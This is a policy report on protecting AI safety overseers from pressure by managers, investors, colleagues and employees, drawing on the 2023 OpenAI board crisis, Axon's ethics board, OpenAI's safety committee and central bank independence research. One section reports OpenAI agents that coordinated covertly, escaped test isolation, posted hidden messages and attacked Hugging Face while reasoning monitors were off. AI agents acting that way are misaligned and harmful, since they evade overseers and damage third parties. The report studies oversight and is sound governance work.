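# Insulating AI safety overseers from pressure by colleagues, investors and employees

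## Who oversees AI safety, and who can press them to give way?

AI safety overseers are people or bodies that AI companies, and some governments, assign to judge whether an AI system or practice is safe enough. They have some power to act on that judgment, whether to decide, block, advise or only report. Internal overseers are part of the company, such as a safety team or a board committee. External overseers work outside it, in a government body, an audit firm or an independent testing group.

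An unpopular safety call is an overseer's decision to delay, restrict or stop something on safety grounds against the wishes of the people it disadvantages. Those people often have some power over the overseer. They may renew the overseer's contract, set the budget or work alongside the overseer. Insulation is any rule that stops people who dislike an overseer's decision from punishing the overseer for it. The law may protect an overseer who still faces pressure in practice, so this report distinguishes legal independence, which is the protection written in the rules, from actual independence, which is the overseer's freedom from pressure at work.

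### Why delays attract pressure

In a hypothetical case, a company plans to release a new model in March. In February, its five-member safety committee finds that the model sometimes bypasses limits on which computers it may access, and delays the release by eight weeks so that engineers can fix the fault. The delay costs the company $400 million in sales. A March release would have carried a 2 percent chance of an accident causing $50 billion in damage, and the fix removes that danger. The expected damage avoided is 0.02 × $50 billion, or $1 billion, which is more than the lost sales, so the committee made a good decision.

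Nobody will be able to see that it did. After eight weeks the record shows $400 million of lost sales and no accident, and a needless delay would have left the same record. Had managers overruled the committee, they would have looked right 49 times out of 50. The sales staff who missed their targets know what they lost and whom to blame, while the people whom the accident would have hurt never learn that they were at risk. (The same blind spot shelters a committee that delays too readily.)

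Critics of drug regulators make the opposite complaint, that officials lean toward delay because the news covers patients harmed by an approved drug but not those who die waiting for one. Part of the difference is who loses from delay. Patients who would have benefited from a drug are scattered, and most never learn that it would have helped them. The people who lose money when an AI model is late are few, can say how much they lose, and may work in the same building as the committee.

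Safety measures can take up a lot of an AI company's time and computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on the models the company meant to release next. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, reported "great cost and delays" to its research from new security rules, and estimated that new monitoring used roughly 20 percent as much computing as the work being monitored. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI took these steps partly because it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in a coming model, Astra. Beaumont's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) reported in late September that the company was also holding back GPT-6.1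 Astra after its researchers raised concerns.

These pauses show what a company loses by delaying more clearly than they show the pressure on overseers. OpenAI's models had already broken out of a test environment and attacked another AI company, Hugging Face, so the danger was obvious, and by September the chief executive, Sam Altman, was publicly calling for a slowdown. Overseers most need insulation when no harm is yet visible and their boss disagrees with them.

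### The main overseers in late 2026

OpenAI has two internal safety overseers. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of staff, assesses model risks and recommends safeguards to management, which makes the final decision. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is a committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. It can require safety measures, up to halting a release, even for a model that meets the company's own thresholds (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, would not tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever halted a release (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*).

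Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose trustees have no financial stake, elects and removes a majority of the company's directors, at present four of seven. Anthropic does not expect the trustees to step into day-to-day decisions, so they influence any one release through the directors they choose.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models with the developers' agreement. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced such agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. By November the center had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced a research agreement with the center's British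 counterpart, the AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute.

Private evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, test models and safeguards, and auditors check a company's practices against a standard, a law or the company's own policies. Their position is often weak. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for instance, the company "may" ask independent evaluators for input, so OpenAI decides whether they take part.

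### Five channels of pressure

Managers control jobs and information. In the invented company, the head of product wants the model released in March and also writes the performance reviews of two committee members. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier point out in *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023) that senior management can disband an internal board at its discretion, and that its members have less protection from repercussions than outsiders do. Managers can also leave everyone in post but withhold test results, send them late, or bury the important page in a long document.

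Reorganization is a less visible way to put pressure on a safety team than dismissal. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks and spread its work among existing teams. OpenAI replied that it had not disbanded the team, and that the research leads for each risk area all reported to its head of safety. Nobody appears to have lost a job, and nothing in the account suggests a punishment, but a manager who wanted to punish a team could break it up in the same way.

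Colleagues can press overseers by withdrawing esteem and cooperation. If a safety committee delays a launch that engineers gave up their weekends for, the engineers may stop inviting its members to lunch and take a week to answer questions that used to take an hour, all without breaking a rule. Overseers then lose a source of information. Schuett and colleagues suggest that a board build good relationships with a few trusted employees, because the company's official account may be slanted. An overseer who loses colleagues' goodwill over one unpopular decision has less information for the next.

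Investors control capital and seldom need to speak to the committee directly to influence it. Anthropic explains that, by default, only stockholders can elect, remove or sue a company's directors, and companies often pay directors in shares. An investor who dislikes the eight-week delay can therefore complain to the directors, who press the chief executive, who presses the committee. Schuett and colleagues add that new investors who care more about profit can shift the whole company's priorities over several rounds of funding.

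Employees can pressure a company by threatening to leave together, which can sway a board that no single manager could. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, an employee revolt and pressure from investors brought him back within four days. Employees can also put pressure on the overseers directly. Google shut down an outside AI council a week after announcing it, partly because of staff petitions against two of its members. But employees can help an overseer by threatening to leave unless the company respects a safety decision.

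Governments control public posts, so a government tester who backed the eight-week delay might answer to a minister who wants the model released. In June 2026 Senator Budd's office (2026) wrote to the White House about reports that the US center had been ordered to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. The center's head resigned that summer, according to National CIO Review's *Federal AI Standards Director Resigns Three Months After Appointment*. By November the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), and its staff were reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News. These reports do not establish that anyone punished the center for a particular finding, but they describe an overseer with little protection from pressure by the president's staff. The center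 also depends on companies to cooperate, because the federal framework for testing frontier models is voluntary. That framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

One person can face pressure through two channels at once. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, joined the SSC in September 2026 while still a senior adviser at the US center. The OpenAI Foundation announced that, as an adviser, he would stay out of all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations. That recusal deals with the conflict of interest in his government post, but it would not stop a superior there from resenting a decision made on the committee.

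### Seven levers of insulation

The people who design an overseer's position can adjust seven things: who appoints the overseer, who can remove them and for what reasons, the length and renewal of the term, pay and equity, budget and staff, access to information, and who can override the overseer's decisions.

An overseer who serves at will can be removed at any time without a stated reason. For-cause removal protection allows dismissal only for stated faults such as neglect of duty, never for disagreement. Schuett and colleagues favor for-cause protection and would also require a special majority for removal. A fixed term is a period of office set in advance, which may or may not be renewable. Staggered terms end in different years, so nobody can replace the whole body at once.

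The effect of a short term depends on who controls reappointment. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's leadership appoints members of the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms and may reappoint them. A chief executive who dislikes a member's advice can therefore let the term expire instead of dismissing the member. Anthropic's trustees also serve one-year terms, but they elect future trustees and management has no vote, so a trustee who wants another year needs the support of the other trustees.

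Overseers need money both for their own pay and to do their work. Axon, a maker of police equipment, paid members of its former AI ethics board $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each meeting they attended. With two official meetings a year, that came to $15,000, which most professionals could afford to lose. Members of Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on content on Facebook and Instagram, reportedly earn six figures, so they have more to lose. Meta funds that board several years ahead through a trust, which makes it harder for the company to cut the money after a ruling it dislikes. Nathan Calvin of the AI policy nonprofit Encode told O'Brien that hopes for the SSC rested partly on whether it could hire its own staff.

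Distance from the company protects a safety board from pressure but limits its access to information. An internal board picks up facts and office habits easily, but management can punish its members. An external board is harder to punish, but it has to rely on public material and whatever the company chooses to share.

An override lets someone else set aside an overseer's decision without dismissing the overseer. OpenAI's leadership can decide without the Safety Advisory Group's participation, and the board can reverse the leadership's decision. An easy override weakens the overseer's other protections, since a chief executive who can easily ignore an adviser has no reason to dismiss them. An override that is difficult and public can protect the overseer, because an executive who wants to release a model has a lawful way to do so but must take personal responsibility for the decision in public.

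The table applies a protective version of each lever to the invented committee and its eight-week delay.

| Lever | Rule for the invented committee | Pressure it blocks | Pressure it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Independent directors choose the members | Managers cannot fill the committee with people sure to approve a March release | Investors can still influence the directors who choose |
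| Removal | Dismissal for stated faults only | Managers cannot dismiss members over the delay | Colleagues can shun them; managers can reorganize the work around them |
| Term | One four-year term, with no renewal | Nobody can offer or refuse reappointment | Members may worry about their next employer |
| Pay and equity | A fixed fee and no shares | The delay costs members no money of their own | Colleagues who own shares still lose, and resent it |
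| Budget and staff | Funds set years ahead; the committee hires its own staff | Managers cannot starve the committee afterwards | Investors can still withhold capital from the whole company |
| Information | A right to see all test results and to run tests | Managers cannot lawfully hide the next fault | Colleagues can stop volunteering what no document records |
| Override | Only the full board, in writing and with reasons | The chief executive cannot release the model alone | Investors, employees or a government can press the board |

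Colleagues and employees are the hardest to guard against. A company can forbid its managers to dismiss a committee member, but it cannot make engineers talk freely to that member or stop them from resigning. Even if the hypothetical committee had all seven protections, by the fifth week 300 engineers could have signed a letter to the board, and the board could have used its override. The model would then be released three weeks early, even though the committee members kept their posts.

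## What happened when AI overseers made unpopular decisions?

### OpenAI dismisses and rehires its chief executive

The directors of OpenAI's nonprofit who dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 had about as much legal protection as a company's overseers can have. The nonprofit controlled the business, the directors chose their own successors, and nobody outside the board could remove them. Microsoft, the largest investor, had no seat on the board. Tasha McCauley, one of the directors, believed when she joined that OpenAI was "structured to resist pressure from investors," according to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site that covered the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company.

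Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, accused its leaders of abandoning their charitable mission. The jury sided with OpenAI (KTVU, *Live updates*, 2026), and Musk said he would appeal. The verdict does not settle who was right in November 2023, but most of the main participants testified at the trial, which also made many of their private messages public.

The directors' main complaint was that they could not rely on what Altman told them. Helen Toner, another director, testified that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). In court filings that GeekWire examined, Altman answered that ChatGPT was only a "research preview" and that the board had been discussing a chat product for months, though he conceded that he had probably not emailed the directors about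 the launch. In a report for the other directors, Ilya Sutskever, a director and OpenAI's chief scientist, accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of creating an environment "not conducive to the development of safe artificial general intelligence," according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026). Altman testified that he had not been trying to deceive the board, according to California Insider's *Altman testifies in OpenAI trial, fires back at accusations of cofounder Musk*.

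On Friday, November 17, Sutskever, McCauley, Toner and Adam D'Angelo voted 4–0 to dismiss Altman. They had told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer and their choice as interim chief executive, only the night before. Murati warned Microsoft 10 to 15 minutes before the board told Altman. The board announced publicly that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it, but gave no examples. The directors also removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, from the board. Brockman, the head of research and a handful of others resigned within hours. Nadella (2023) at first backed the new arrangement, writing in *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella* that Microsoft remained committed "to Mira and the team."

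By Saturday evening Microsoft had a second plan, which was to create a new subsidiary that could take in Altman and anyone who followed him. Its lawyers had the subsidiary ready to register on Monday morning. GeekWire found that Microsoft estimated the cost of absorbing OpenAI's team at about $25 billion, enough to match employees' pay and the shares they had been promised but did not yet own. Meanwhile, McCauley and other directors heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been an "evil coup."

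On Sunday Altman returned to OpenAI's headquarters, but the board declined to reinstate him and hired Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, to replace Murati as interim chief executive. Nadella then announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to lead a new research team. He later testified that this was not his preferred outcome, but that the worst outcome would have been for OpenAI's people to leave for a competitor.

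The employees' letter began circulating on Monday. About 500 people had signed at first, according to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023). By the end of the day, 747 of 770 employees had signed, or 97 percent, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). They threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. The letter said Microsoft had assured them of "positions for all OpenAI employees," as Data Center Dynamics' *Majority of OpenAI employees say they'll quit and join Microsoft* reported. Sutskever signed it, contradicting his own decision of three days earlier. Venture investors were looking into legal action, and competitors were courting both staff and customers. The other three directors were still prepared to find out whether the staff would leave.

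Employees also had money at stake. OpenAI had been arranging for them to sell some of their shares to investors led by Thrive Capital, at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. Investors were unlikely to pay that for a company whose staff were leaving. Thrive was also leading the investors' efforts to bring Altman back. Signing the letter therefore helped protect the employees' payout if the board gave way, and they had jobs waiting at Microsoft if it did not. Many who signed were surely loyal to Altman or angry at how the board had acted. But they risked little by signing and had not heard the board's reasons, so the 97 percent figure is weak evidence of what they would have thought of those reasons.

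By Tuesday the argument had moved on to who would replace the directors. Altman exchanged messages with Nadella and two other Microsoft executives about which candidates they could accept. Kevin Scott, one of those executives, gave a "strong, strong no" to Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, according to GeekWire's *Strong, strong no*. GeekWire also reported Nadella's testimony that he had objected to Greene and one other candidate because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. He said that Altman and other OpenAI insiders had asked for his views, and that the board could have ignored them. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, thought the former Treasury secretary Larry Summers was too risky a choice, but Summers joined the board anyway.

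That night OpenAI announced Altman's return. Altman and Bret Taylor told the staff in *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board* that the new board would be Taylor as chair, Summers and D'Angelo. Three of the four directors who had voted for the dismissal resigned, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. The old board won some concessions. D'Angelo stayed, the new directors ordered an investigation, and Altman returned without a board seat, though he had it back by March 2024. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI at the time, testified that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the old. When Musk's lawyer pointed out that Nadella had proposed nobody who had worked on safety, Nadella replied that safety had not been the problem and that the board needed "the right sort of maturity,"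 according to GeekWire.

### Did pressure defeat the board or correct it?

Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, treats the episode as a failure of insulation. On this reading, the directors used their full power to dismiss Altman, and people with no formal say reversed the decision by threatening to take away everything the board governed. One researcher who signed the letter wrote that without Altman and Brockman "there will be no OpenAI left to govern" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023). The directors' seats were legally secure, but OpenAI's staff, capital and much of its computing power could go elsewhere.

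Staff and investors can also be seen as having corrected a board that would not explain itself. The directors refused to give specific reasons for the dismissal, according to PBS's *Sam Altman reinstated as OpenAI CEO with new board*. Nadella, whose company had invested $13 billion, testified that he could not get clear answers from them either, and called the affair "amateur city." Nobody could remove the directors or appeal their decision, so if they were wrong, a threat to leave was about the only check available.

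Both readings fit most of the facts, but Sutskever's change of mind counts against the idea that a better explanation would have saved the decision. He had written the report on Altman and knew the board's reasons as well as anyone, yet he still voted to bring Altman back. He testified that he feared the instability would destroy OpenAI, and called the reversal "a Hail Mary." A full account on Friday might have kept some employees from signing and made Microsoft slower to act, but Microsoft would still have had an interest in keeping the team together, and the employees in the share sale.

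Giving way may also have been the safer choice by the directors' own standards. The letter alleged that the board had told executives that allowing OpenAI to be destroyed could be consistent with its mission. That might be true if the work stopped, but if 700 people had moved to Microsoft, they would have continued similar work at a company with no nonprofit board above it. The job offer therefore weakened the board's strongest threat, which was to let OpenAI fail.

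In December 2023 a committee of OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review Sam Altman's dismissal. The firm interviewed dozens of people and read more than 30,000 documents. OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024) pointed out that OpenAI published only a summary of the report. WilmerHale found that the dismissal was caused by a breakdown in trust, not by concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but had moved fast, without warning those most affected, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond. The firm concluded that his conduct "did not mandate removal."

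This finding warrants some caution. The directors who commissioned the review owed their seats to the settlement that brought Altman back, and outsiders cannot tell how the lawyers dealt with the passage about safety in Sutskever's report without seeing the full review. Trust and safety are also hard to separate when the board relies on the chief executive for information about safety. Musk's lawyers alleged at the trial that Altman had released one model without a safety review and wrongly told colleagues that it did not need one. Still, neither the review nor the reported testimony shows the directors trying to delay or restrict a particular model that November.

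The dismissal was not an unpopular safety call by this report's definition, and it is poor evidence of how staff and investors would react to one. An eight-week delay would threaten employees far less than losing a chief executive they liked and a share sale they were counting on. The case is more relevant to how a board enforces a safety decision. If a chief executive ignores a board's order to halt a release, the board's last resort is dismissal, and the industry has now seen how badly that can go for the board.

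### Google's council and Axon's board

Google's external AI council had much weaker protection than OpenAI's board and ended under far less pressure. Google announced the council in March 2019 with eight members, plans for four meetings that year and no power over any product. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her statements about transgender people and immigration. Others objected to a member who ran a drone company. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew. Google then closed the council before it had met, saying it could not work as intended.

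About 2 percent of Google's workforce signed the petition, compared with 97 percent at OpenAI, though critics outside Google added to the pressure. The council had not yet decided anything, so the employees were objecting to its membership, and many would have said they were defending ethical standards. Google abolished the whole council instead of dismissing James, so a rule protecting each member from dismissal would have made no difference unless it also stopped the company from abolishing the council.

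Axon's AI ethics board made an unpopular safety decision in the spring of 2022, when its members voted eight to four against even a limited police trial of drones armed with Tasers, the electric stun weapons that Axon makes. Then a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Nine days later Axon announced that it would develop Taser drones to stop school shootings. The board's advice did not bind the company, so Axon could go ahead without punishing or replacing anyone.

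Nine members, a majority of the board, resigned within days, and Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, paused the project. Like OpenAI's employees, the members used a joint departure as leverage, and it worked better than their vote had. But they could do this only once, and after resigning they no longer had a say in what Axon did next. It later set up a new advisory council. Axon had paid the members only modest fees, which gave it little influence over them and made resigning easier.

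In 2019 the same board had advised Axon not to put face recognition on its body cameras, and Axon had agreed. The board had no formal power then either. The outcome in 2022 was probably different because Smith wanted the drones much more than he had wanted face recognition, and because he felt after Uvalde that he had to act quickly.

### The Safety and Security Committee asks for delays

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which can require the company to halt a release, has delayed models without any known conflict. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the Musk trial that there had been "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models," answering a question that O'Brien had asked without success six months earlier. On many other occasions, he said, the committee had asked for more data before its final review, which also delayed the model. Kolter said nobody had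 pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by lawyers critical of OpenAI's restructuring, quotes the exchange from the transcript and calls it encouraging.

The committee is partly insulated from management. Altman left it in 2024, and Kolter sits on the nonprofit's board but not the business's. When Kolter described the committee to O'Brien, though, its other three members sat on both boards. All of them were part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employed anyone to help them oversee the company. Paul Christiano joined in September 2026, becoming the second member without a vote on the business's board.

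Kolter's testimony is the best evidence so far that an AI company will accept a delay from its own overseers. Its strength depends on which models the committee held back, for how long and at what cost, but neither Kolter nor OpenAI has made those details public. Managers who accept a three-day wait for a missing test result might resist a two-month delay. The committee may also have asked only for delays that it expected managers to accept. The testimony covers only two requests, and even if half of all such requests met resistance, there would be a one-in-four chance that neither of these did.

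The requests for data may be the more useful precedent. A committee that asks for another test result can delay a release without declaring the model unsafe, and managers who object have to argue against gathering more information. But outsiders can't tell such a delay from ordinary slowness, so they give the committee neither credit nor blame for it.

### The months before the Hugging Face attack

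Kolter gave this testimony on May 12, 2026. OpenAI researchers later disclosed that the company's AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) had been communicating on an improvised message board since that same day. The agents were supposed to be working in isolation from one another. Kolter's account of an untroubled committee therefore doesn't cover the events that followed.

Not For Private Gain reconstructed the events from OpenAI's disclosures, news reports and an outside investigation. A team at OpenAI noticed the agents' messages as early as May but did not understand their significance. On June 27, staff responding to suspicious activity traced it to a test of the models' hacking abilities and advised that stopping the test "was not required." On July 4 the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI's repair incidentally wiped the message board, and the tests resumed on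 July 7. The agents found another way to communicate and got back onto the internet. Around 700 of them then took part in a weekend-long attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, stealing internal credentials and copying private code. OpenAI took a week to realize that its own models were responsible, by which time Hugging Face had already announced the break-in. During these tests, OpenAI was not running the monitors it uses to read its models' written reasoning.

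At several points somebody could have made an unpopular safety decision by stopping the tests, but as far as anyone outside OpenAI can tell, nobody did. Nothing public suggests that managers pressured the staff who advised continuing in June. Those staff may have misjudged the danger, and insulating them from pressure would not have prevented that.

The committee's part is still not publicly known. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the SSC about the earlier escapes, or whether it had acted on them. If nobody told it, it had no chance to use its power to halt releases, much as the 2023 board had no chance to use its power over ChatGPT because its directors learned of the launch from social media. If somebody did tell it, the committee either saw no need to act or acted without success. A right to receive incident reports promptly would address a failure to inform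 the committee, while a committee that knew and did nothing might need more expertise, more staff or more nerve.

OpenAI has said that the SSC will oversee its investigation of the incident. That gives the committee a reason to ask questions, but it also puts it in an awkward position, because one of the questions is what the committee itself knew.

Members of Congress have pressed OpenAI for a fuller account, with limited success. In reply to a first round of letters, OpenAI promised closer monitoring and tighter limits on internet access during tests but did not include a log of the hack, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says*. The Office of Representative Casar listed other gaps in the reply, including the instructions and scoring incentives given to the models and whether OpenAI had identified every unauthorized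 action they took. On September 9 the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) asked how OpenAI had missed nearly 20,000 covert messages that its agents posted on public websites, and whether it had restricted what the outside investigators could see. The senator also asked for a list of earlier incidents, citing an OpenAI employee's remark that "related incidents have been happening for a while."

### What so few cases can show

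These cases are unrepresentative because of how they became public. The disputes at OpenAI, Google and Axon were too heated to keep private. The SSC's two delays came to light because a co-founder sued the company and a lawyer asked a question that revealed them. An overseer who asks for a delay and drops the idea after many objections leaves no public trace. Neither does one who approves a model because they foresee the objections, although insulation is meant to help that overseer most.

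The cases also can't be compared with one another to find out which protections work, because what the overseers asked for differed at least as much as their protection did. OpenAI's 2023 board had the strongest legal position of any of these overseers and suffered the worst defeat, but its directors were trying to remove a popular chief executive in the middle of a share sale. Axon's board, which got its pause with almost no legal position, was objecting to a product that did not yet exist. These outcomes therefore don't show that legal protection is harmful.

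The events of November 2023 show that a board's decision may not hold even when the board has full legal power and secure seats. Kolter's testimony, if accurate, shows that AI companies don't always fight their own overseers over a delay. These cases don't show how often either happens, or whether for-cause protection or a longer term would have changed any of the outcomes. Answering those questions would take records of many overseers facing similar decisions under different rules. Courts and central banks have kept such records for decades, but AI companies have few such overseers and publish little of what they decide.

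## Does protection from dismissal change decisions?

A for-cause clause has four parts: the grounds on which an employer may dismiss the office-holder, the notice and hearing required beforehand, a person who judges whether a ground exists, and a remedy if the employer breaks the rules. If any part is missing, the others protect the office-holder much less than they seem to.

### The parts of a for-cause clause

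Suppose the invented company's chief executive wants to dismiss the chair of the safety committee over the eight-week delay. How easily the chair can be dismissed depends first on the permitted grounds. American laws on independent commissions usually allow dismissal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office," according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). Neglect and malfeasance are faults in how someone does a job, but inefficiency is a looser term, and the chief executive could say that a chair who cost the company $400 million in sales was inefficient. "Loss of confidence" would be looser still, since it covers any disagreement. A clause can also name forbidden reasons, as European law does by barring companies from dismissing a data protection officer for doing the job.

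Without notice and a hearing, the chair may learn of the dismissal by email and read the reasons a week later, when the model is already on sale. If the company alleges that the chair missed four meetings, the chair has no chance to point out that managers had cancelled two of them. Notice also gives the other directors time to object.

Someone then has to decide whether the chair neglected the job. If the chief executive decides, he or she can dismiss the chair for any reason by calling it neglect. Independent directors would judge more fairly, though investors can pressure them. An outside arbitrator is harder to pressure but knows less about the company.

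Back pay is the weakest remedy. A chair who earns $200,000 a year and has three years left would get $600,000, or 0.15 percent of the sales lost to the delay, and a company in a hurry would readily pay that. Reinstatement is stronger, but courts are generally reluctant to make a private employer take back a senior employee, and an order that comes a year later is too late to preserve an eight-week delay. The clause therefore has to keep the committee's decisions in force while the dispute goes on.

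A short version for the chair might read:

1. The company may remove the chair before the end of the term only for a serious crime, dishonesty toward the company, repeated failure to do the work, or lasting incapacity. A good-faith safety decision is never a ground, whatever it costs.
2. The company must give the chair and every director its reasons and evidence in writing, 60 days before a hearing at which the chair may answer.
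3. An outside arbitrator, whom the chair and the independent directors chose when the chair took office, decides whether the company has proved its case.
4. Until the arbitrator rules, the chair stays in office and the committee's decisions stand. A removal without a ruling has no effect.

Under this draft, the company could not dismiss a chair who is honest and diligent but mistaken. It would have to use the full board's override instead. A chair accused of a crime would also stay in the post for two months, so a longer version of the draft would allow suspension on full pay while another member of the committee took over.

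### Central bank governors in law and in practice

There is no public record of how clauses protecting overseers from dismissal have worked at AI companies, and the longest record comes from central banks. A governor who raises interest rates is in a similar position to a safety committee, because the increase soon hurts borrowers and politicians, while the benefit is inflation that doesn't happen. A government facing an election may want a governor who will cut rates instead.

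*Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti, 1992) scored the central bank laws of up to 72 countries from 1950 to 1989 on 16 criteria, from 0 (least independent) to 1 (most independent). The criteria covered the governor's position, who sets monetary policy and who wins a dispute over it, how much weight the law gives to stable prices, and how freely the government can borrow from the bank.

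On dismissal, a law scored 0 if the executive could dismiss the governor unconditionally, 0.83 if it allowed dismissal only for reasons unrelated to policy, and 1 if it had no provision for dismissal. In an American company, someone whose contract had no such provision could usually be dismissed at will, because that is the default there. The scale did not cover hearings or remedies. Dismissal was one of four items about the governor that together carried a fifth of the total weight. A country that moved from unconditional dismissal to dismissal only for reasons unrelated to policy would have raised its overall score by only about 0.04, when scores in the 1980s ranged from 0.10 for Poland to 0.69 for West Germany.

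Cukierman and colleagues also counted how often each country replaced its central bank governor, because laws leave gaps and governments sometimes ignore them. Argentina's law gave governors a four-year term, but by tradition they offered to resign whenever the government or even the finance minister changed, and they lasted about a year on average. Frequent replacement gives a government many chances to pick someone obedient, and a governor who expects to leave before the next election has little reason to start policies that take a long time to work. Across all the countries, the length of the legal term and the decade together accounted for only about 7 percent of the variation in turnover.

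Among the 21 industrial countries, those with higher legal scores tended to have lower inflation. The estimates imply that a country with West Germany's score would have had annual inflation roughly three percentage points lower than one with Belgium's score of 0.17. Turnover was low in all of these countries and did not predict which had more inflation. Among the 51 developing countries, turnover predicted inflation but the legal score did not. An increase from two new governors a decade to nine went with a rise in inflation from, for example, 11 percent to about 42 percent.

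The poorer countries' laws were about as strong as the industrial countries', with median scores for the two groups of 0.33 and 0.34. Cukierman and colleagues suggest that industrial countries followed their laws more closely. The researchers also sent specialists a questionnaire about practice, such as who won when the bank and the government disagreed. In the 22 countries with enough data, the answers predicted inflation but the legal score did not. However, the specialists already knew their countries' inflation rates and may have assumed that a country with low inflation must have an independent bank.

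Alesina and Summers (1993) found that industrial countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation, and found no sign that they had slower growth or higher unemployment.

This evidence doesn't strongly support protection from dismissal in particular. When Cukierman and colleagues separated the parts of the legal score, limits on lending to the government accounted for the whole result in industrial countries. The rules on the governor's appointment, term and dismissal added nothing significant. A lending limit binds whoever holds the post, so a government gains less by replacing the governor. The nearest equivalent in an AI company would be a rule against releasing a model until it passes a stated test, which would bind even a timid committee.

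### Does protection lower inflation?

Countries whose voters hate inflation may protect their central bank and keep prices stable, but prices might have been stable without the protection. Japan in the 1980s had one of the lowest scores for legal central bank independence among industrial countries, 0.18, and inflation of only 3 percent. Cukierman and colleagues attribute the low inflation to a finance ministry that was unusually hostile to inflation and had strong influence over the bank. If officials elsewhere were just as hostile to inflation and also wrote protective laws, researchers would credit the laws for low inflation that the officials' attitude had produced.

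The turnover figures have a different weakness, because inflation can cause governors to lose their jobs. Dreher, de Haan and Sturm (2007), in *Does High Inflation Cause Central Bankers to Lose their Job?*, examined 137 countries from 1970 to 2004 and found that higher inflation made a governor's replacement more likely. Once they allowed for this, turnover no longer significantly predicted inflation. Dreher, Sturm and de Haan (2010), in *When is a central bank governor replaced?*, linked governors' departures before the end of their legal terms to elections and political instability. Some turnover therefore results from general upheaval rather than a dispute over interest rates.

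Sturm and de Haan's *Inflation in Developing Countries* (2001) had already cast doubt on the measure. After they controlled for other influences, turnover was often no longer linked to inflation, and the link was significant only when the sample included countries with very high inflation.

Cukierman and colleagues found that high inflation in one decade predicted more turnover among central bank governors in the next, and that high turnover predicted more inflation. They concluded that each contributed to the other. They also warned that low turnover is weak evidence of independence, because an obedient governor may stay for many years. President Nixon, for example, pressured Arthur Burns, the chair of the Federal Reserve, without dismissing him.

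Later researchers have tried to meet the objection by comparing each country with itself. A nation's dislike of inflation changes slowly, so it can't easily explain a jump in inflation just after a change of governor. Bolhuis, Mano and Thorell (2026), in *The Macroeconomic Consequences of Undermining Central Bank Independence*, studied 132 changes of governor between 2000 and 2024 in 28 countries, counting the euro area as one. They classed a change as political if the government had pushed out the old governor or picked the new one for short-term political reasons, and all three read the news reports on each doubtful case. They followed the economy after each announcement and compared it with those of countries that had no such change, allowing for trends already under way.

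After a political change of central bank governor, short-term interest rates fell, inflation rose and the economy grew faster for a while. Professional forecasters also expected politically appointed governors to raise rates less in response to inflation. The effects were larger when the new governor held unorthodox views, such as support for coordinating with the finance ministry, so some of the change may come from the governor's beliefs rather than fear of the government.

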